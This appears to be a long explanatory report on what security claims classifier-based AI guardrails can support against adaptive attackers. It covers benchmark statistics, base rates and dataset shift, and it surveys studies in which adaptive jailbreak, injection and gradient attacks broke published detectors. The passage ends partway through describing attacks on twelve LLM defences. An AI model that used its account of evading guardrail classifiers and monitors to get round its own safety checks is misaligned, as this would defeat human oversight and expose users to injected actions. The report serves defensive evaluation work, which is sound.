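# Security guarantees for classifier-based AI guardrails against adaptive attackers

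## Guardrail classifiers, their attackers and three kinds of claim

A guardrail is a learned classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system, usually a large language model, and blocks those it scores as unsafe. Developers add guardrails because a model's training to refuse harmful requests has proved too easy to get around. Anthropic runs them alongside its Claude models, chiefly to block help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Google has built them into Gemini. Researchers have publicly released several more, some to detect harmful requests and others to detect instructions hidden in the material that AI agents read.

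Some of the people a guardrail is meant to stop will be adaptive attackers, who know how the defence works and change their attacks to suit it. What a developer can truthfully promise against them is a separate question from how often the classifier is right in ordinary use. Cryptographers have long written such promises precisely, specifying the attacker's powers and the conditions for winning in advance. It is not obvious how much of that practice carries over to a classifier trained on examples.

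### From a request to a decision

When a language model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A guardrail can work directly on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained small classifiers of this sort, known as probes, to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe they tested takes a weighted sum of each token's activations, averages the sums over the whole prompt, adds a constant and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. Write x₁ … xₙ for the activations of the n tokens, w for the learned weights, b for the constant and σ for the squeezing function. The score is then

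s = σ( (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

and the guardrail blocks the prompt if s is above a threshold τ. Otherwise the prompt goes through.

Better probes replace the plain average with a more sophisticated method. Many guardrails classify the text itself instead of the activations, usually with another language model that is often smaller than the one it protects. Most of these also produce a score and compare it with a threshold, although a prompted general-purpose model may return only a verdict.

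Probes need little extra compute because the protected model has to compute its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model. They also combined the two, relying on the probe alone when its score was very low or very high and sending the uncertain prompts in between, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars are wide.

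A threshold means little apart from its classifier. The experiments in *MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of guardrails for groups of AI agents, used a threshold of 0.9 for a detector called PromptGuard and 0.5 for another called TS-Guard, but the two detectors' scores are not on a common scale. *MAS-Guard* also reports a setting that let text through when one of PromptGuard's companion scanners crashed. Guardrails also differ in what happens after a block. Under the safeguards described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the user of Claude Fable 5 gets a notice and an answer from a weaker model.

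Guardrails also differ in which part of the conversation they read. An input filter reads only the prompt, so it can stop a request before the model writes anything harmful, but it has to predict what the answer would be. An output filter reads the answer. Because chat products display answers word by word, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced an output filter that updates its score at every token and cuts the answer off once the score crosses a threshold. An output filter can miss a harmful answer that looks harmless without the prompt. An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested one that checks the prompt first and then each batch of the answer together with the prompt. It used about 50% more compute than the separate input and output filters it replaced.

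### Two error rates and an example detector

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of attacks in a given set that it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks.

A hypothetical detector illustrates these rates. It reads the whole exchange, and users see only whether it has blocked them. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless exchanges, it misses 10 attacks, a miss rate of 1%, and blocks 50 harmless exchanges, a false positive rate of 0.5%. At that false positive rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block about 5,000 of them daily. Real systems can do better. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

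The developer can trade one error for the other by moving τ. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more benign requests. In their first comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chat logs, and then measured how well it resisted attack. With Fable 5, by contrast, Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, and it calls these extra refusals a safety margin. The company can widen or narrow this margin by moving the classifier's boundary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a later change that made the biology classifier trigger on far fewer benign requests.

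So an error rate applies only to one threshold and one test set. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the Jev guardrail classifier gave much higher scores on average to the harmful prompts in one benchmark, AdvBench, than to the unsafe prompts in another, XSTest. A threshold that works very well on AdvBench may therefore catch fewer harmful prompts elsewhere. The false positive rate is the more reliable of the two figures. Honest users do not write their requests with the guardrail in mind, so next month's requests will probably resemble this month's, while attackers have a strong incentive to change their attacks.

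A bypass has to pass the guardrail and produce the harmful result. When the guardrail misses an attack, the model behind it may still refuse or give a useless answer. Conversely, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek in June 2026 that the company's classifiers run separately from the model, so a user who talks the model out of its refusals has not switched them off. Studies do not always measure the same outcome. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* mainly measured whether the system delivered a response, and a delivered response may contain no harmful help.

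### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model to get help that the developer wants it to withhold, and the people at risk are mostly outside the conversation. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file for an AI agent to read. The victim is often the agent's user, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent may, for example, leak private data, delete files or send emails that its user never authorised. Injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

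The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" are used inconsistently. NIST classifies some attacks by the user as "direct prompt injection", and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he constantly saw people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

The two attacks pose different problems for a classifier. A request for a nerve agent recipe is harmful no matter who makes it. A request to forward a message to a certain address is harmless when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from a web page, so an injection detector has to consider the source of an instruction. The detector in *AgentRedBench* (2026) is therefore placed where tool responses return to the agent. Four better-known guard models, including Llama Guard, were trained on chat-style text rather than tool output.

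### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues and NIST between them distinguish four levels of access to a classifier.

| Access | What the attacker gets | Usual way of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | Weights, architecture and internal states | Compute which changes to the input lower the score |
| Scores only | A number for each input submitted | Estimate those changes from differences between scores |
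| Decisions only | "Blocked" or "allowed" for each input | Search along the boundary between the two |
| No feedback | Nothing from the target | Attack a substitute model and hope that the result transfers |

Limiting an attacker's access to a classifier protects it less than one might expect. NIST reports that recent methods for attacking a classifier through queries alone typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Much of that research concerns images, which can be altered in tiny steps. Text can't, so attacks on a text guardrail may need more queries. However, products readily reveal their classifiers' decisions. The notice that Fable 5 shows after a block helps honest users, but it also lets an attacker distinguish attempts that failed at the classifier from those that failed at the model. Anyone who downloads an openly released guardrail such as TS-Guard has full knowledge of it from the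 start.

Attackers who plant injections are often in the bottom row of the table, because a poisoned web page may send nothing back to them. But they can usually open an account with the product and test their injections there.

Cryptographers have long agreed that a defender should assume the attacker knows a system's design. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that security must not depend on keeping the design secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". In the modern version, which Petitcolas (2023) states in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, security must lie only in the choice of keys, and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. Because any secret may leak, a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

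Kerckhoffs's principle allows designers to keep details of a system secret, provided that the security claim would still hold if those details leaked. Sharma and colleagues left certain details out of their paper to protect their system.

The closest thing a guardrail has to a key is its set of trained weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke a series of defences for image classifiers, allows a defender to keep the weights secret but holds that the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be allowed to submit queries. Weights make a poor key because retraining a classifier does not produce an independent replacement, whereas the owner of a cipher can instantly draw a new random key that the old one reveals nothing about. NIST cites several papers in which separately trained models learned intersecting decision boundaries,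 which helps attacks on one model work on another, so an attacker who trains a decent substitute has in effect guessed part of the key.

### Three kinds of claim

The easiest security claim for the developer of the example detector to make to customers is about average performance on a sample, such as that the detector caught 99% of the attacks in its test set. Sharma and colleagues make this kind of claim when they report that their guarded system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Such figures are easy to check and useful for comparing two versions of the same guardrail.

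An adaptive attacker, however, searches for prompts that the detector misses rather than drawing them at random from the test set. Ten attacks got past the example detector, and anyone who finds one of them can reuse it with a 100% success rate until the detector changes. The best probes built by Kramár and colleagues performed about as well on their test data as far more expensive language-model classifiers, and their findings shaped the probes that Google deployed. Yet they write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

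The developer could instead pay people to attack the guardrail and report that they failed. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants to attack an early version of their system. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none found a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. This is better evidence than a score on a fixed test set, because people who fail can change their approach and try again. But it covers only the people who took part, with the skill, pay and time they had. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, write that red-teaming establishes only "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible".

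Cryptographers aim for a stronger guarantee that limits the success of every attacker in a stated class. For the example detector, the guarantee might be that no attacker who knows the design, sees only decisions, makes at most 10,000 attempts and computes for at most a year on a given machine has more than a one-in-a-million chance of finding a bypass. Nasr and colleagues explain that formal definitions of security cover all possible attackers who meet some computational condition. A common condition is that the attacker's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They add that breaking the defence must be very difficult computationally, so a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not qualify.

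Guardrails are far from having such a bound. NIST states that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, which would hold however much computing power the attacker had. This doesn't rule out proofs that assume limited computing power, which are more common in practical cryptography, or proofs for narrower classes of attack, such as all changes to an input within fixed limits. Kezins and colleagues found that the safety claims for current guardrails, including Anthropic's, rested only on red-teaming results.

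The three claims differ in what would refute them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) requires every defence to come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one a claim is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Suppose a new attack beats the example detector every time. The 99% figure would still be correct, because the attack was not in the test set, and so would the report on the hired attackers, because they did fail. The bound would be false if the new attacker stayed within the stated class, so it is the only one of the three claims that covers attacks nobody has written yet.

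## What a benchmark accuracy figure establishes

The example detector caught 990 of the 1,000 attacks in its test set. Whether this result applies to other attacks depends on where the 1,000 came from. Suppose the developer drew them independently and at random from a source such as a large collection of jailbreaks shared online, which we can describe as a probability distribution D. The 1% miss rate on the test set then estimates the miss rate on D, which is the chance that the detector lets through a new attack from the same source.

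The estimate has a margin of error, because another 1,000 draws might have produced 6 misses or 15. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible miss rates, computed by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a common choice when errors are rare. With n test attacks, an observed miss rate m and z = 1.96, its two ends are

( m + z²/2n ± z·√( m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

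Ten misses in 1,000 give a confidence interval for the miss rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the developer can fairly claim to catch between 98.2% and 99.5% of attacks from D. Even a perfect score would not establish a miss rate of zero, because a detector that misses 0.3% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching 1,000 in a row.

The formula gives too narrow an interval if the test attacks resemble one another. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on twelve published families of jailbreaks. In one family, the 500 prompts shared a single harmful request and differed mainly in the string of characters attached to it, so they carry much less information than 500 independent attacks would.

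### Attackers do not draw at random

Let M be the set of all attacks that the detector misses. The test estimates the probability that a random draw from D falls in M, but an adaptive attacker searches for a member of M directly. Attacks in M may be rare in D and still be easy to find, for instance if all ten missed prompts in the test set use the same trick. A prompt written next month to beat this detector may have had almost no chance of being drawn from D, so the interval gives no information about it. Testing a million more attacks from D would narrow the interval but still give no information about such a prompt.

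Averages can mislead even about attacks that are already public. If a share wᵢ of the test attacks belongs to family i, and the detector misses a fraction mᵢ of that family, the test measures

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

but an attacker who knows the results will use the family with the largest m. One of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious examples. On the Llama 3 model, with the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, MTK caught 74% of attacks on average across the twelve families. It caught just one of the 500 prompts in the family with the repeated request.

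### AUC, F1 and the threshold in use

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. It also equals the detection rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Most of that range is irrelevant in practice, since nobody would run a guardrail that blocked 40% of harmless inputs. False positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC, so a detector that caught no attacks below a 1% false positive rate and every attack above it would still have an AUC of 0.99.

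A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* reports that the first version of Prompt Guard, a small open classifier for jailbreaks and injections, had an AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The larger model in the second version caught 97.5% with an AUC of 0.998, so a difference of 0.011 in AUC separates a weak detector from one that appears excellent. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four kinds of detector that read a model's internal signals, each on four language models. Average AUCs reached 0.962, but none of the detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average at a 1% false positive rate.

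The F1 score hides the threshold in another way. It combines recall, which is the share of attacks that the detector blocks, with precision, the share of blocked inputs that really are attacks:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts blocked attacks, FP blocked harmless inputs and FN missed attacks. The example detector, with counts of 990, 50 and 10, has an F1 of 0.97. But FP grows with the number of harmless inputs in the test, so changing the mix of attacks and harmless inputs can raise or lower the score. Two detectors with the same F1 may also make different errors, one missing many attacks and the other blocking many harmless inputs.

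The detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate is a more useful figure. Cunningham and colleagues likewise fixed the refusal rate before they measured resistance to attack. The threshold should also stay the same throughout the evaluation. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, complain that evaluators often tune it separately for each dataset or don't disclose it. The operator of a deployed product can't tune it for each dataset, because the operator doesn't know which dataset the next prompt will resemble.

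### Most blocked requests may be harmless

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious and that the example detector performs in production as it did in testing. Out of a million requests a day, 100 are attacks, and the detector blocks 99 of them. It also blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, so only about 2% of the roughly 5,100 blocked requests are attacks.

In general, if a share q of requests is malicious, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then

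share of blocked requests that are attacks = q·d / ( q·d + (1 − q)·f )

When attacks are this rare, the false positive rate f matters much more than the detection rate d. Raising d from 99% to 100% would add one correct block a day. Cutting f to 0.05% would remove 4,500 wrong blocks a day, and about one block in six would then be an attack. Half of the blocks would be correct only if f fell to about 0.01%. The same detector has an F1 of about 0.04 on this traffic, compared with 0.97 on the test set.

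Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what happens when a request is blocked. It may be fine if the user only gets an answer from a weaker model. It would be a terrible basis for closing accounts. Staff reviewing the blocked requests would read about 50 for each attack they found.

Test sets rarely have a mix like this. The pooled test set in *From Detection to Decision* (2026) holds 41,981 attacks and 5,630 harmless examples, so 88% of it is attacks. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) uses nine benchmarks that range from entirely harmless to entirely harmful. The mix does not affect the two error rates, which researchers can measure separately on attacks and harmless inputs, but precision and F1 from such a set do not apply to a service.

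### Unfamiliar datasets

So far we have assumed that D is the same in the test and in the service. Several studies have measured what happens when D changes but no attacker adapts to the detector.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compiled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

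A likely reason is that many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Such shortcuts may not be the whole explanation, since removing the most suspicious features hardly changed the AUC. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

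A confidence interval for benchmark accuracy accounts only for random sampling from one mixture of prompts, so accuracy can fall far below it on a different mixture. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrails on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, classified 85.3% correctly, with a 95% interval from 83.4% to 87.1%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public datasets and 33.8% on 145 prompts that were new to the study. The gap doesn't prove that Qwen3Guard had trained on the public prompts, because the new set is small and its prompts may be harder.

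For prompt injection, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen released detectors on three benchmarks. Two of them, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents that use tools for jobs such as banking and customer service. The third, BIPIA, plants instructions in emails, tables and code. Liu set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on each benchmark. Four of the results show how little one benchmark may reveal about another:

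| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

Across all the detectors, rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were practically uncorrelated. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which explains its excellent score on that benchmark. The data also included most of the attack strings that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught these strings inside tool outputs no more often than strings it had never seen. The form of the training examples apparently mattered more than the attacks they contained.

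False positive rates also shift, even though honest users don't adapt to the guardrail, so the developer has to measure them on representative traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a set of curated instructions, and then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. MTK blocked between 12% and 27% of the harmless prompts, depending on the language model. On Llama 2, it had an average detection rate of 96.5% but blocked nearly a quarter of harmless requests. When they set the threshold on real users' prompts instead, the average detection rate fell to 57.0%.

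Over-blocking tests check for this problem directly with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced one called NotInject because some detectors had learned to treat single words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite guardrail blocked 2 of the 113 NotInject prompts with one such word and 12 of the 113 with three.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 of 0.988 and blocked 1.2% of the harmless prompts in its own test set. It also blocked 31% of the harmless prompts about security and related topics that they selected from public chat collections. Moving the threshold did not solve the problem, because the detector gave many of these prompts scores above 0.9, as high as those of real attacks. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so 31% is not an estimate for ordinary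 traffic, but a company whose customers are security engineers might see a rate closer to it.

### Two developers' documents

Meta's model card for Prompt Guard 2 is better than many. It reports the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate alongside the AUC, both measured on a private benchmark that uses different datasets from those in training. It also warns that attackers may develop attacks to get past the classifier, but it doesn't report how well such attacks work. The card omits the benchmark's size and any confidence intervals, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the benchmark is private.

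The 97.5% in the card and the 10.4% on BIPIA can both be correct because Meta tested detection of direct jailbreaks, while Liu tested detection of instructions inside other content. Prompt Guard 2 is also meant to flag only prompts that explicitly try to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of safety classifiers, counts a harmless request inside a jailbreak template as harmless. Flagging such a prompt could be a success under Meta's definition and a false positive under that of *BELLS-O*. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* lists a recall of 97% for Prompt Guard 2 on one injection dataset and an F1 of 0.24 on another.

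OpenAI offers developers a guardrail that uses a language model to check whether an agent's actions, and the data its tools return, fit the user's request. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reports results on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contain a violation. With the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, the guardrail catches 98.6% of violations at a 1% false positive rate. With the smaller gpt-4.1-nano, it has a respectable AUC of 0.943 but catches no violations at that false positive rate, so at least six of the 500 harmless conversations must have scored at least as high as the highest-scoring violation.

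OpenAI also lists a precision of 1.000 for the default model at a threshold that catches 95% of violations, which means the guardrail flagged none of the 500 harmless conversations. That result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, if only one conversation in 10,000 contained a violation, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. The document includes no confidence intervals, no results from real traffic and no test against an adaptive attacker.

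### What the averages are good for

A developer choosing between two guardrails can learn a lot by running both on the same data at the same false positive rate, if the data resemble what the product will handle. Liu recommends using the agent's own tool outputs. This resemblance also matters when setting a threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds carried over better between two collections of real users' prompts than from a curated collection to either of them.

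Detection rates on public attacks also measure protection against people who copy those attacks, which matters in practice. The catalogue entry for the first version, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, argues that less motivated attackers usually fall back on common techniques that are easy to detect. For these attackers, a collection of published jailbreaks may reasonably approximate D, though a popular new jailbreak can make the collection out of date within days.

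A low benchmark score is more conclusive than a high one. An adaptive attacker can always start with the published attacks, so a detector that misses nearly all of the AgentDojo injections at a tolerable false positive rate will not stop that attacker. A high score doesn't establish that a detector will withstand adaptive attacks. Liu treats the study's detection rates as upper bounds because an attacker who targeted a specific detector would lower them.

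## How published defences fared against adaptive attackers

Four studies between 2017 and 2025 give an idea of how far an adaptive attacker can push a detector's detection rate below its rate on published attacks. In each, researchers studied how other people's published defences worked and designed attacks against them. Three of the studies concern image classifiers, which had this problem years before chatbot guardrails existed.

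An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Most of the results below come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. The attacker may usually change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8, a limit written as ε = 8/255. Because the limit is exact, the accuracy that a defence's designers report under attack is easy to refute. Anyone who pushes the accuracy lower while staying within the limit has shown that the reported figure was too high.

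### Ten detectors of altered images

By 2017 many designers had given up on labelling adversarial examples correctly and were trying instead to detect and reject them, which is close to what a guardrail does. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know the detector existed. The second knew everything about it, including its weights. The third knew how the designers had trained it but had to practise on a copy trained on different data.

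Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors evaded all ten. Five did not force this attacker to change the picture noticeably more, three forced slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple pictures.

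One of the ten detectors, a small neural network that reads the inner layers of the image classifier, resembles the activation probes that now guard some language models. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, which was not designed to evade it, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. The attacker with full knowledge fooled both the classifier and the detector with invisible changes. Keeping the weights secret would not have helped much, because attacks developed on a copy trained on the other half of the training data worked 84% of the time, or 98% with somewhat larger changes. Of the ten detectors, those that were themselves neural networks did worst.

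Another detector worked well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the standard attacks happened to alter pixels along the border, which are almost always black in the original images. An attacker can avoid changing those pixels, and on CIFAR-10 the detector could not tell altered images from ordinary ones. A prompt classifier that recognises which dataset a prompt came from relies on the same kind of shortcut.

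The detector that held up best runs the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off and flags a picture if the answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered pictures. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly robust detector, but their revised attack succeeded 98% of the time. The revised attack had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as it would have without the detector, though the changes were still too small for people to see. They call this detector the only one of the ten that is "not completely broken". A failed attack may therefore be evidence of a good defence or of a poor attack, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

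### Why masked gradients looked like robustness

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. The attacker computes the gradient, changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats this up to several thousand times. A defence can make this search fail even though images that fool the classifier still exist just as close to the original, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a step that rounds pixel values makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so it no longer gives the attacker a useful direction. Adding randomness makes the gradient point in a different direction each time the attacker computes it.

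*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks that estimated useful gradients in other ways bypassed six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Some defences lost most or all of their measured accuracy. Thermometer encoding rewrites each colour value as a string of ones and zeros. Its designers had measured 50% accuracy under attack at about ε = 8/255, which a new attack in *Obfuscated Gradients* reduced to 0%. They had also measured 80% when they combined the encoding with training on adversarial examples. That fell to 30%, which is lower than the same kind of training achieves without the encoding. Another defence randomly resizes and pads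 each picture. Its designers had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients* used an attack that allowed for all the randomness, and accuracy dropped from 32.8% to 0.0%.

The study also lists five warning signs of masked gradients, though it cautions that the list may be incomplete. One sign is that an attack that ignores the gradient does better than one that uses it. Another is that an attacker who may change the picture without limit still fails, even though that attacker could replace the whole picture. Designers then began to use the list as a test, and reported that their defences showed none of the signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the signs do not cover every case of masking, so a defence can pass the test and still appear robust because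 its gradients are masked.

A guardrail that shows users only "blocked" or "allowed" also hides its gradients, so a failed gradient attack against it is weak evidence about how many bypasses exist.

### Thirteen defences whose designers had tried to break them

Designers began attacking their own defences adaptively before publishing. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether the defences had improved too. They picked thirteen from recent leading conferences to represent a variety of ideas, and got around all thirteen. They reported on every defence they picked, so they did not omit any that resisted. The designers of twelve of the thirteen replied and confirmed the results.

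The table gives some of the results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Defence | Measure | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Accuracy under attack | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | Accuracy under attack | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Share of attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | Accuracy under attack | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, first version | Accuracy under attack, 5% false positives | 30% | 11% |
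| Asymmetrical adversarial training, second version | Accuracy under attack, 5% false positives | 55% | 37% |

The detector The Odds are Odd flagged 0% of adversarial examples under adaptive attack. This is lower than its false positive rate, so it was less likely to flag an altered picture than an ordinary one. Its designers had assumed that random noise affects adversarial examples differently from normal pictures. This was true of the examples that existing attacks produced, but an attacker can produce examples for which it is false.

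Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques against the thirteen defences, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had given their attack a goal that did not quite match breaking the defence, so even a perfect search could have failed. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. AutoAttack, an automated suite of attacks widely used as a standard test, had only partial success against two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. They conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. They also offer an informal theorem that for every attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, which is why surviving any fixed list of attacks proves little.

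Asymmetrical adversarial training is the most instructive entry because its designers seemed to have made no mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to resist their attack, but they cut its accuracy considerably. They did not reduce it to zero, and they doubt that anyone could lower it much further. The defence is simple and shows no sign of masked gradients, and running the attack longer with more random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They note that any such judgement will be empirical, since the defence comes with no proof.

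### What lasted

Two of the nine claims in *Obfuscated Gradients* survived, and both came from versions of adversarial training. The idea is to attack the classifier throughout its training and teach it to label the altered pictures correctly. In the best-known version, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018, the designer looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

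Here x is a training picture, y its correct label and δ the attacker's change to it. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker, who finds the worst permitted change for the current weights. The minimisation represents the designer, who adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed picture. Training alternates between the two steps thousands of times, so the attacks keep adapting as the classifier improves, unlike in training on a fixed stock of old attacks.

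*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* measured 47% accuracy for Madry's 2018 classifier at about ε = 8/255 and could not refute its designers' claims. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack and records any stronger attack that people find, now puts it at 44.04%. An ordinary classifier scores 0%. The best entry, from 2024, reaches 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unaltered pictures, and its designers used 300 million additional synthetic images to train it. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object instead of ten, the best score listed is 42.66%.

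This is real progress, and attackers have not undone it despite having years to try, but it is still a weak result by the standards of computer security. Even on an easy task, against an attacker who may make only tiny changes to the pictures, the best classifier gets more than a quarter of them wrong. The protection is also specific to the kind of change the classifier was trained on.

The scores can also still fall. The MeanSparse classifier scored 75.28% with AutoAttack, which would rank it first, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes it as the most robust on CIFAR-10 and gives the older figure. Only a proof could guarantee a minimum score against any later attack. Some defences, such as randomised smoothing, come with such a proof for a bounded set of changes.

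Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained at ε = 8/255 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the gap was 8.5 points at ε = 4/255. Nobody knows whether a text guardrail would lose as much accuracy, but raising the example detector's false positive rate by one percentage point would triple the number of harmless requests it blocks.

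### Twelve defences for language models

Designers of defences for language models mostly did not build on this experience. They typically tested their defences by reusing a fixed set of known jailbreaks or injections, or by running a generic attack without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues complain that testing in the field had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. In October 2025 they published the results of attacking twelve well-known defences. Three add instructions to the prompt, and three train the protected model to resist attacks. Four are detectors that screen text before or after the model reads it, and two look for injections with a test whose details the attacker is not supposed to know.

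They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. What the attacker could see varied with the method of attack, and they used four:

- Gradient attacks adapt the hill-climbing method from images. Nasr and colleagues used one against a single defence, because changing a word can have large and unpredictable effects and these attacks are still unreliable on text.
- In the reinforcement-learning attacks, a language model proposed inputs, saw the defended system's responses and a score, and learned from them. It had five tries in each of 32 sessions per target, and it had read the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
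- In the search attacks, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Against the four detectors, it received both the detector's score and its verdict.
- For the human attacks, they held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know which defence, if any, was in place.

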